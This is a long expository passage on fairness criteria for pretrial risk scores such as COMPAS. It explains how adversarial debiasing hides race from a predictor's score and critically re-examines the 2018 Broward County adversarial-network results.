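The theorems show that the criteria can't all be met, but not which one to give up. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) defend estimating each defendant's risk as accurately as possible and detaining everyone above a single threshold, a rule that satisfies neither demographic parity nor equal FPRs. They trained a model to predict violent rearrest for 3,377 defendants in the Broward County records, left race out of the inputs, and set the threshold to detain 30% of them. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the rule would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. More Black defendants had a high estimated risk, partly because more of them had prior arrests.

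Such a gap can arise even when base rates are equal. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, more of that group will lie above a high threshold, and it can have more false positives. Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. The false positive rate depends on everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, but on this view discrimination concerns decisions at the threshold, where a Black and a White defendant with equal risk should be treated the same.

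*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a case in which the FPR improves while people's treatment gets worse. Prosecutors start charging people with minor drug offences, and most of those charged are Black. The new defendants pose little risk of violence and go free before trial. This adds Black defendants who don't reoffend without adding any who are wrongly detained, so the Black FPR falls. In ProPublica's counts, about 1,640 additional Black defendants with no flag and no new arrest would bring the Black FPR down to the White level, but the same 805 people would still be wrongly flagged.

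In the other case, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made a model's predictions less accurate. They grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and gave everyone in the group its average score, which moved many people below the detention threshold. Equalizing the FPRs this way lowered the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Those still detained were "simply unlucky", in the paper's words, rather than the riskiest defendants.

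Both cases show that equal FPRs do not guarantee fair treatment. They are weaker objections to equalized odds, which also constrains the FNR. Hiding high-risk defendants among low-risk ones raises the FNR, and the extra drug arrests do not change the existing FNR gap. Neither case shows that an error-rate gap is harmless or uninformative.

An example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows how a gap in error rates can be informative. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants reoffend. A malicious official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores all information about White defendants and scores them all at 20%. The official then detains anyone above 30%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for both groups, yet no White defendant is detained. If a fifth of Black defendants fall into the top category, the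 false positive rate is 15% for Black defendants and zero for White defendants. A calibration check would not reveal the discrimination. The gap in error rates gives a reason to look for it but does not prove it, since a real difference in the spread of risk could produce the same figures.

The single-threshold rule avoids this abuse only because it requires the best available estimate for every defendant. Its fairness therefore depends on how accurately the estimates reflect actual risk, which rearrest records measure imperfectly. Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that detention may do more social damage when the defendant is Black, which could justify separate thresholds. In a longer version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) ask designers to weigh the consequences of each policy directly instead of imposing a formal criterion. They cite a 2019 Idaho bill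 that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, a proposal that never passed.

Chouldechova's analysis suggests that error rates can also measure who bears the burden of being flagged. If a flag lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, then among people who would not have been arrested again, the average Black sentence exceeds the average White sentence by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added a year to a sentence, Broward's 21-point gap would mean an average difference of about two and a half months. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Black defendants bear this extra burden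 even if the scoring was even-handed, so an error-rate gap can be a reasonable measure of harm and still be poor evidence of discrimination.

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, asks whether a plainly fair predictor could violate the usual criteria. In his test case, people in two rooms hold coins with known chances of landing heads, and the predictor looks only at the coin. Say that room A has 15 coins with a 60% chance of heads and five with a 20% chance, while room B has ten with an 80% chance and ten with a 20% chance. On average ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads. If the predictor forecasts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%, the expected results are:

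| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share forecast to land heads | 75% | 50% |
| FPR | 60% | 20% |
| FNR | 10% | 20% |
| PPV | 60% | 80% |

The forecasts don't depend on the room, and it is hard to see whom they wrong. Yet they violate demographic parity, equalized odds and equal PPVs. They are calibrated, because a coin with a 20% chance of heads lands heads equally often in either room. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

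The coin case shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It settles little about COMPAS, because it assumes that the stated chances are correct and that nothing unjust determined who holds which coin. Both assumptions are disputed in Broward County. *People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects to the comparison itself, because the predictor knows each coin's own chance, whereas a risk tool estimates a person's chance from other people's records.

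Checking calibration can expose real faults. COMPAS is well calibrated by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. But it is poorly calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff holds women to a stricter standard. Even so, good calibration is weak evidence of fairness, since the malicious official's scores are also calibrated.

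Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defends error measures in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that a score's predictive accuracy bears on what an official should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's counts, it is 1.5 for Black defendants (805 to 532) and 0.8 for White defendants (349 to 461). It looks as though the courts tolerate more false alarms per missed rearrest when defendants are Black. Hellman treats such a disparity as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it.

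Infra-marginality weakens even the suspicion of bias. In the invented county, one cutoff on a calibrated score produces nine false positives and four false negatives in group A, and three false positives and eight false negatives in group B. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is six times as high in group A, although the same cutoff applied to both groups. A defender of Hellman's view can reply that using one cutoff for both groups is a choice, and that officials who know its effects are responsible for them. That is a serious argument about responsibility, but it does not show that the score is biased.

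Hellman also expects more accurate algorithms to reduce the disparity. A perfect predictor would eliminate it by making no errors, but smaller gains in accuracy don't guarantee a reduction. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent rearrest, the AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76) than for White defendants (0.75), yet the FPR was still much higher for Black defendants.

Equalizing Hellman's ratio is also a different goal from equalized odds. If both groups had COMPAS's combined error rates of about 35%, there would be 0.96 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and 1.56 among White defendants, so the disparity would reverse.

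## How an adversary removes information about race from a score

The ordinary training loss does not include race, so a developer who wants equal error rates has to change the training objective. Adversarial debiasing adds a penalty that grows as the adversary gets better at guessing race from the score. If the best possible adversary guesses race no more accurately with the score than without it, the score carries no information about race.

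### Where the method came from

Training two models against each other is an older idea than its use for fairness. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. It became popular after Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one neural network to produce fake images and a second to tell them from real ones. In theory, training ends when the fakes match the real data and the second network gives every image a 50% chance of being real.

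Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied similar adversarial training to image classifiers that learn from synthetic pictures but have to work on photographs. To make the classifier's hidden layer (the numbers it computes between input and output) look the same for both kinds of picture, they attached a second classifier that predicts which kind a picture is, and trained the hidden layer to make those predictions fail. They did this with a *gradient reversal layer*, which passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ when training works backwards to find how each weight affects the loss. The second classifier learns in the normal way, while the layers below the reversal layer are adjusted in the opposite direction, which makes the second classifier's task harder.

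The same arrangement becomes a fairness method if the second classifier predicts a person's sex or race. Edwards and Storkey tried this on census and hospital records, aiming for demographic parity. Their adversary took the hidden layer as input. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) wanted a particle physics classifier whose output did not depend on uncertain experimental conditions. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, they gave their adversary only the final output and showed that this was enough to remove the dependence.

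Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, studied which data to train the adversary on. They predicted income from census records in which 67% of the people were men. The adversary had a stronger effect, and results varied less between runs, when it trained on equal numbers of men and women. In most cases, training the adversary on even 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, noticeably reduced the gaps between men and women. The method needs the sensitive attribute only during training, so a court could use the finished score without entering anyone's race.

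### One round of training

The predictor has weights *W* and the adversary has its own weights *U*. In the procedure of Louppe and colleagues, applied to defendants, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The predictor scores a random batch of defendants.
2. The adversary converts each score into a probability that the defendant is Black.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the recorded races and adjusts *U* to lower the adversary's loss, leaving *W* alone. It can repeat the first three steps several times so that the adversary keeps up with the predictor.
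4. The predictor scores a new batch. Training now holds *U* fixed and adjusts *W*, both to improve the forecasts of rearrest and to make the adversary's guesses worse.

For the last step, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, who applied the method to the Broward County records, use the loss

*L* = *L*_y − α × *L*_d

where *L*_y is the predictor's loss on rearrest, *L*_d is the adversary's loss on race, and α is the adversary weight. Because of the minus sign, anything that raises the adversary's loss lowers *L*. Setting α to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large α makes hiding race almost the only goal. Gradient reversal has the same effect on the predictor. The gradient of *L* with respect to *W* is ∂*L*_y/∂*W* − α · ∂*L*_d/∂*W*, which is what a reversal layer with λ = α delivers.

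If the adversary has learned that high scores usually belong to Black defendants, lowering a Black defendant's score or raising a White defendant's would make its predictions worse. The update can do both by reducing the weight on inputs that differ between the groups, such as prior arrests, so the two sets of scores move closer together. If one group's scores are still more spread out than the other's, the adversary can learn to use that difference, and later rounds of training will reduce it too.

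The adversary has to receive the score itself rather than a flag that jumps from 0 to 1 at a cutoff. A tiny change in one of the predictor's weights usually leaves such a flag unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the predictor can't learn from the adversary.

Edwards and Storkey point out that the predictor can trivially defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless to a judge. The term *L*_y rules this out by rewarding accurate forecasts. They also found that the two models have to stay roughly in balance, because the predictor gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the predictor's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%.

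### What the adversary sees decides what it enforces

An adversary that sees only the score pushes the predictor towards demographic parity, while one that also sees whether the person was rearrested pushes it towards equalized odds. Entropy explains why. The entropy of race, *H*(G), is the lowest average loss available to someone who knows each group's share of the population and nothing else. In the data that Wadsworth and colleagues used, 59% of people were Black and 41% White. The best blind guess gives everyone a 59% chance of being Black, and its average loss is

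−0.59 × ln 0.59 − 0.41 × ln 0.41 ≈ 0.677 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

The conditional entropy *H*(G | S) is the lowest average loss for someone who also sees the score S. Extra information cannot make the best guess worse on average, so *H*(G | S) is at most *H*(G). The two are equal only if the score is independent of race. If the best possible adversary still has a loss of 0.677, then the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and any cutoff flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

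An adversary that also sees the outcome Y has a lower ceiling, *H*(G | Y), because rearrest rates differ by race and so the outcome alone helps predict race. The predictor can't change that, but it can keep the score from adding any information about race. *H*(G | S, Y) equals *H*(G | Y) only if the score is independent of race among people with the same outcome. Black and White defendants with no new arrest are then equally likely to score above any cutoff, so their false positive rates are equal. By the same reasoning, the false negative rates are equal among defendants with a new arrest.

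ProPublica's counts give these quantities for COMPAS, using the flag in place of the full score. Of the 6,150 Black and White defendants in ProPublica's data, 60% were Black.

| What the adversary sees | Lowest possible average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.673 |
| The flag | 0.645 |
| The outcome | 0.666 |
| The flag and the outcome | 0.643 |

Giving the adversary the flag lowers its best achievable loss by 0.028 nats if it is not also given the outcome, and by about 0.022 if it is. Both reductions are small, even though the tool's false positive rates for Black and White defendants differ by 21 percentage points. An adversary's loss therefore has to be very close to what it would be without the flag before it is good evidence of equal treatment.

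The choice of adversary matters because, when base rates differ, a useful score with equal error rates still contains some information about race. An adversary that sees only the score would penalise that information, even though equalized odds allows it.

A developer can also enforce half of equalized odds by training the adversary only on people with one outcome. Training it only on defendants who were not rearrested equalizes false positive rates but does not constrain false negative rates. In the census data, Beutel and colleagues found that training the adversary on low earners most narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model classified low earners correctly, and training it on high earners most narrowed the corresponding gap for high earners.

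*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proved that the best adversary's success at guessing race sets an upper limit on the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the share flagged. An adversary can always copy the flag, guessing "Black" for everyone flagged and "White" for everyone else. In ProPublica's counts, this would be right for 58.8% of Black defendants and 65.2% of White defendants. Adding the two figures and subtracting 100 gives 24 points, which is the difference in the shares flagged. The best adversary does at least as well on this measure, so its result can't be smaller than the gap. If the adversary also sees the outcome, a similar measure limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

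Madras and colleagues prefer to use the hidden layer as the adversary's input, since it contains more information than the score and so makes the adversary stronger. This is useful if others will reuse the hidden layer for other predictions. But officials who use a risk tool see only the score, and equal error rates do not require a hidden layer free of information about race. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that removing this information from the hidden layer may reduce accuracy.

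### The projection term

Subtracting the adversary's gradient does not guarantee that a step will make race harder to guess. The predictor may gain so much accuracy from relying on a racially revealing input that the penalty fails to stop it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, added a correction for this. Write *g* for the gradient of the predictor's loss and *h* for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights *W*. Their method moves *W* a small step in the direction opposite to

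*g* − proj_h *g* − α*h*, where proj_h *g* = [(*g* · *h*) / (*h* · *h*)] *h*.

The middle term, the projection, is the part of *g* that lies along *h*. Removing it from *g* stops the accuracy goal from raising or lowering the adversary's loss, so only α*h* affects that loss.

Take a predictor with two weights, *g* = (3, 1), *h* = (1, 0) and α = 1. Both gradients are positive in the first weight, so lowering that weight would improve the forecasts and also make race easier to guess. With a step of size η, the two methods compare as follows:

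| | Vector that the step moves against | Change in the adversary's loss | Change in the predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction, *g* − α*h* | (2, 1) | −2η | −7η |
| With the projection | (−1, 1) | +η | +2η |

With plain subtraction, the step still lowers the adversary's loss despite the penalty. The projection first removes (3, 0) from *g*, which leaves (0, 1), and subtracting *h* then gives (−1, 1). Race becomes harder to guess, but the forecasts of rearrest get worse. In this example, a smaller α keeps the forecasts from getting worse. With α = 0.1, the vector is (−0.1, 1), which raises the adversary's loss by 0.1η and lowers the predictor's by 0.7η.

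Plain subtraction with α = 4 would also have given (−1, 1). In any single step, the projection is equivalent to changing α by (*g* · *h*) / (*h* · *h*), which is 3 in this example. Over a whole training run, however, the two methods can end at different solutions. Plain subtraction can stop at a compromise where *g* = α*h* and the two terms cancel. At that point the projected update is −α*h*, which still raises the adversary's loss. The projected update is zero only where both gradients are zero. With the projection, α therefore affects how fast training removes information about race more than how much accuracy the predictor loses in the end.

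Evidence is mixed on whether the projection helps in practice. In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, Celis and Keswani (2019) altered the income labels in census data to strengthen their correlation with sex. At every level of correlation, the projected update brought the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners closer together than plain subtraction did. Changing how quickly α shrank during training made little difference, as expected from the argument above. But their training objective also directly penalized the gap between the groups, so the result may not apply to the method of Zhang and colleagues.

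In *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) found no benefit from the projection for demographic parity. They tuned each method until the group with fewer positive predictions received them at about 90% of the other group's rate. Accuracy on census data was then 83.3% with the projection and 83.1% without it. A developer who can tune α may be able to get most of the projection's benefit by doing so.

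### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first is that, when training ends, the adversary does no better than it would without using the score. They assume that the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's, and that both models converge. They also assume that some setting of the predictor gives everyone the same output and that some setting of the adversary makes no use of that output.

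The proof shows that, once both models have converged, the adversary predicts race no better or worse than it could without the score. If it did worse, training would move it towards not using the score, so it would not have converged. If it did better, the predictor could raise the adversary's loss by moving towards a constant output, so the predictor would not have converged.

The other two propositions use the entropy argument. If the best possible adversary has a loss equal to *H*(G), the score satisfies demographic parity. If that adversary also receives the outcome *Y* and its loss equals *H*(G | Y), the score satisfies equalized odds.

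Neural networks generally break the convexity assumptions, as Zhang and colleagues admit in a footnote. Other adversarial methods have a similar gap between proof and practice. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their contest converges if each step can change the fake data's distribution directly, but in practice training adjusts a network's weights. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply for this reason, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same limitation. *FairITR* (2026) uses an adversary to make treatment recommendations independent of a sensitive attribute, but its guarantee holds at the global optimum, which training may not reach.

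Even with perfect training, the goals of accuracy and independence from race can conflict. Louppe and colleagues show that if some score is both as accurate as possible and independent of the sensitive attribute, the ideal solution of the contest between model and adversary will have both properties. Often no such score exists, because inputs such as prior arrests both predict rearrest and carry information about race. In their version, which has no projection, the adversary weight then determines how much accuracy to give up for independence.

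The assumption that the adversary is the best possible one can also fail without any sign during training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify Twitter messages while hiding the author's race, as inferred from location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time, and the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict race from the network's hidden layer. In one example the adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the new classifier 56.0%. On another task the new classifier reached 63.1%.

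An adversary can fail to predict race even when information about race remains, because its training lags behind changes in the predictor. A single risk score is easier to audit than a hidden layer, since researchers can compare error rates on people outside the training data. That comparison is better evidence than the adversary's loss.

### An invented example and a census test

Zhang and colleagues first tried their method on invented data with two groups of equal size, r = 0 and r = 1. Each person has a hidden trait that is higher on average in group 1. The predictor receives the person's group and a noisy measurement, u, of the trait, and predicts an outcome that depends on the trait. The outcome occurs for about 76% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

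Ordinary training gave a model whose log-odds were roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, so belonging to group 1 raised the prediction. Training for demographic parity gave 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The weight on the group label r became negative because u is one unit higher on average in group 1, and subtracting r cancels that difference. Deleting r would not have been enough, because u also carries information about group.

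The example also shows that demographic parity can reverse the order of two people's predicted risks. For two people with u = 1, the ordinary model predicts a 67% chance of the outcome in group 0 and 80% in group 1. The debiased model predicts 77% and 65%, although the person in group 1 is more likely to have the outcome. It can adjust each group's predictions directly because group is one of its inputs. A recidivism model that does not take race as an input would have to make a less precise correction through inputs that correlate with race.

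A second experiment used word analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" Before debiasing, the model's top answers included "nanny" and "maid". Afterwards they were mostly medical occupations, such as "pediatrician" and "surgeon", though "nurse" remained first.

The third experiment is closest to recidivism prediction. Using census records, Zhang and colleagues predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected variable and equalized odds as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression, and the adversary saw both its output and the person's true income bracket. A false positive here is a lower earner whom the model predicts to be a high earner. On 16,281 test cases the error rates were:

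| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| FNR | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap in false positive rates between men and women fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which meant 249 more errors. The adversary narrowed the gaps largely by adding errors of the type each group had few of before. The model wrongly predicted high earnings for 193 more women and missed 222 more high-earning men, while false positives among men fell by 164. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 89% for women and from 83% to 82% for men.

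The model did not reach demographic parity, nor was it meant to. It predicted high earnings for 12% of women and 22% of men, compared with 8% and 25% before. In the test data 11% of women and 30% of men were high earners.

Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so the false negative rate could still be up to about five points higher for women than for men. The figures also come from one training run with the adversary and one without, so they don't show how much the result would vary between repeated runs.

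Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with those of Beutel and colleagues on the same census data. Their adversary, in the Beutel study, narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 11.8 points to 7.0 but widened the gap in false positive rates from 6.8 points to 14.7. The comparison is a weak test of the two methods because the predictors were making very different kinds of error before either adversary had any effect. Beutel and colleagues report false negative rates between 7% and 18%, far below those of Zhang and colleagues.

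At first, training the census model got stuck in local minima, settings that no small step improves, and often produced models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by setting α to √t at step t, so that it grew during training and reached 100 by step 10,000. To keep the growing penalty from making training diverge, they shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t.

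The adversary's design may have contributed to the drift. Its formula pushes the predicted probability towards 0 or 1, then uses the true income bracket only in products with that number. When the number is close to 0, as it can be for people predicted to be low earners, the products are also close to 0, so the true bracket has little effect on the adversary's output. For those people, the adversary behaves much like one that receives only the score, which is the kind that enforces demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

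They describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor choices of settings such as α and the step size quickly make it diverge. Later work has had similar trouble. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), for example, the accuracy of adversarial debiasing on census data varied more than that of two simpler penalties.

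## The 2018 experiment on the Broward County records

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on census data. A few months later, Wadsworth and colleagues at Stanford University applied a simplified version to the Broward County records and presented the results at a fairness workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. According to them, nobody had yet published an adversarial model of recidivism. They argued for building one because, if Black people are more likely to be imprisoned than White people who behave the same way, a risk score should not add to that disparity with harsher predictions.

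The 2018 paper's introduction makes two incorrect claims about COMPAS. The first is that a Black defendant who does not reoffend is more likely to be rated high risk than a White defendant who does. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest and 52% of White defendants with one. The claim is also false if only scores of 8 or more count as high risk, since Flores and colleagues' figures at that cutoff are 14% and 20%. The second claim is that Black defendants in general are almost three times as likely as White defendants to be rated high risk. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants, a ratio of 1.7. At a cutoff of 8, the ratio is about 2.5, based on counts in Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a fairness-auditing toolkit. The claim probably comes from ProPublica, which reported a threefold difference at that cutoff,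 but only among people who were not rearrested.

### Two networks joined by one number

Wadsworth and colleagues kept only the records of Black and White defendants and split them into 8,230 for training and 2,213 for testing. Their predictor is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network then computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a new arrest, and converts it into a probability. It flags anyone whose probability is above 0.5.

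The adversary uses a single layer of 100 units to predict the person's race from the logit. It has 301 weights, while the predictor has more than 65,000 between its two hidden layers alone. The adversary weight α is 1, so raising the adversary's loss improves the predictor's objective as much as lowering the predictor's own loss by the same amount. The experiment uses no projection term.

Wadsworth and colleagues also tried giving the adversary a hidden layer of the predictor as input. That version was less stable and needed more tuning, and they judged the adversary that saw only the logit to be "just as powerful and less finicky". Using only the logit makes sense for a risk score, since officials never see the hidden layer. Louppe and colleagues had already attached an adversary to the output in 2016, although Wadsworth and colleagues thought only Zhang and colleagues had done so before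 them.

Wadsworth and colleagues also trained a version aimed at equalized odds, in which the adversary received the true outcome as well as the logit, but they published no results for it. They present results only for the demographic parity version, whose adversary received only the logit, although they use error rates to compare it with other methods.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess some of the settings. Wadsworth and colleagues give the learning rate as e⁻⁴, which is 0.018 if taken literally but probably means 0.0001, and they don't report how many rounds of training they ran.

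### The results

| | COMPAS | Plain network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR gap (percentage points) | 17 | 15 | 1 |
| FNR gap (percentage points) | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| Gap in shares flagged (percentage points) | 18 | 21 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 70% | 70% |

The network trained without an adversary had gaps about as large as those of COMPAS, so the disparity does not depend on Northpointe's secret formula. Adding the adversary nearly eliminated all three gaps. The AUC fell by 0.02, and accuracy, rounded to the nearest percentage point, did not change, although the rounding could hide a loss of up to 22 correct forecasts.

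The advantage over COMPAS is less certain. An AUC of 0.66 is low for COMPAS, since Flores and colleagues found about 0.70 in both groups. In ProPublica's counts, the AUC would be 0.65 if calculated from the flag alone instead of the full ten-point scale. If Wadsworth and colleagues scored COMPAS on its flags and their own networks on full probabilities, they understated how well COMPAS ranks people. Their records may also have been harder to rank. In ProPublica's analysis of the time until rearrest, the ten-point score ordered 66.4% of pairs correctly.

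The adversarial network lost some calibration. On graphs of the rearrest rate at each level of predicted risk, the two groups had similar rates under COMPAS, while the new network showed what Wadsworth and colleagues call a slight bias, most visible around the cutoff of 0.5. They give no figures, but both the loss and its location are expected in theory. If the error rates match at every cutoff, a given score multiplies the odds of rearrest by the same factor in both groups, so Black defendants keep the higher odds they started with, 1.63 times those of White defendants at ProPublica's base rates. At a score where half of all defendants are rearrested, the rates would be about 55% for Black defendants and 43% for White defendants. Where the overall rate is 10%, they would be about 12% and 8%. The difference is largest in the middle of the scale, near the cutoff for flagging someone.

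Wadsworth and colleagues also compared which inputs each network relied on. The plain network depended mostly on the seriousness of the charge, age and prior offences. The adversarial network made more use of six of the ten most important inputs, which they interpret as using "more holistic information". But it may instead have offset the racial information in prior offences by giving weight to other inputs that correlate with race, much as Zhang and colleagues' debiased model put a negative weight on group membership. Such an input would look important even if it contained little information about anyone's risk.

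### Whether the figures fit together

The 2,213 test records and 8,230 training records add up to 10,443, which is hard to match with anything ProPublica published. Its two-year file has 6,150 Black and White defendants. Its larger file, as Barenstein describes it, has 10,331 people of all races after ProPublica's exclusions. Some of ProPublica's data has multiple rows for the same person, such as the 13,344 rows for 10,314 people in its analysis of time to rearrest. If Wadsworth and colleagues used such data, the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the networks look more accurate than they are.

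The base rate in their sample is also unknown, which makes the results harder to judge. In the two-year file, nearly half of the defendants were rearrested. At that base rate, an AUC of 0.70 would give an accuracy of about 65% at the best cutoff, if the scores of people with and without a new arrest follow bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 70% fits a base rate closer to one third. Barenstein counted 3,473 people with a later arrest among the 10,331 in the larger file (34%), which includes people whom ProPublica could follow for only about 15 months. A tool that flagged nobody in that file would be right 66% of the time.

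Whether all three gaps can be small at once depends on this base rate. When both error gaps are zero, the gap in shares flagged equals (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. At ProPublica's base rates, 70% accuracy with balanced errors means a TPR of about 70% and an FPR of about 30%. The gap in shares flagged would then be 0.40 × 12, or about 5 points, while Wadsworth and colleagues report 2 points.

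The remaining error gaps could account for part of the difference. Write p_B and p_W for the base rates of Black and White defendants, *a* for the Black FPR minus the White FPR, and *b* for the White FNR minus the Black FNR. Then

gap in shares flagged = (1 − p_B)*a* + p_B*b* + (p_B − p_W)(TPR_W − FPR_W).

Wadsworth and colleagues publish only the sizes of the gaps, not their directions. If both error gaps had reversed, giving White defendants the higher FPR and Black defendants the higher FNR, *a* would be −1 point, *b* would be −2 points, and the gap in shares flagged would fall to a little over 3 points. That gap would fall to 2 points if the base rates in the test set were 9 points apart instead of 12. A reversal would be expected from an adversary that targets demographic parity, because flagging equal shares of two groups with different base rates means going past equal error rates.

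The figures fit more easily with a base rate of one third, but this is because the network would flag few people. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a network with an AUC of 0.70 and a cutoff of 0.5 would flag only about 15% of people. Its FPR would be 9% and its TPR 28%, so it would miss roughly seven in ten of the people who were later rearrested. Equalized odds would then produce a gap of about 2 points in the shares flagged, without any reversal. A tool that flags few people has little room for gaps in its FPR or in the shares it flags. Wadsworth and colleagues publish only the differences between the groups' error rates, not the rates themselves, so readers cannot tell whether their network narrowed the gaps by spreading errors more evenly or partly by flagging fewer people.

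The 2018 COMPAS figures have an inconsistency that the base rate does not explain. The formula reproduces Responsibly's calculation on 5,278 defendants from the two-year data, where the gaps are 20.3 points in FPR, 21.2 in FNR and 24.5 in shares flagged. Applied to the 2018 gaps of 17 points in FPR and 22 in FNR, with ProPublica's base rates, it gives a gap of 23 points in shares flagged, but the reported gap is 18. Rounding accounts for about one point of the difference, and lowering both base rates to around a third removes only about one more. The three figures are consistent only if White defendants in the test set were rearrested at nearly the same rate as Black defendants or more often. Otherwise, Wadsworth and colleagues must have used different cutoffs or different people for different rows. Counts of flags and rearrests by race would settle the question, but they published none.

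### What one test set can establish

All the results come from a single division of the data, without error bars. At ProPublica's base rates, the test set would contain about 634 Black and 550 White defendants with no new arrest, and about 672 and 357 with one. If the true error rate in each group is *r*, the standard error of the gap is

√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*_B + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*_W],

where *n*_B and *n*_W are the numbers of Black and White defendants with the outcome in question. With *r* at 35%, that is 2.8 points for the FPR gap and 3.1 points for the FNR gap. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true gaps could be as large as 6 or 8 points.

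The FPR gap is 14 points smaller than the plain network's and the FNR gap is 25 points smaller, differences too large for chance to explain. But the exact values of 1 and 2 points are uninformative, because even a network with no true gap would show gaps that small in only about a quarter of test sets of this size.

This good result may be partly due to how the model was selected. Wadsworth and colleagues chose their network after trying different numbers and sizes of layers, learning rates and values of α. They looked first for settings that gave the adversary a high loss, and then for accurate forecasts. They don't say which data they used to compare the settings. If they used the test set, they would have tended to pick a version whose gaps happened to be small on those 2,213 records, and its gaps would probably be larger on new defendants. Tuning on a third, separate set of records would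 have avoided this problem.

Later research strengthens the case for repeated runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that fairness measures varied widely between training runs, and even between successive passes through the data in a single run, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. A network's accuracy can therefore hold steady at 70% while its error-rate gap depends on when training stopped. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found similar instability across 20 random splits of COMPAS and census data. For one small group, the gap in shares flagged exceeded a fixed limit in only about half of the splits. Black and White defendants are much larger groups, so their results should vary less.

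*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) questions whether there was a gap to close. Across 100,100 logistic regressions trained on COMPAS data over 100 splits, the average model had nearly equal error rates across groups with no fairness method applied, which the study calls surprising. This result conflicts with the plain network's gaps of 15 and 27 points. Random variation between splits probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Bechavod and Ligett's *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) averaged the results of an ordinary logistic regression over five splits and still found gaps of 20 and 30 points. Choices such as which inputs to use and how to define the groups probably matter too.

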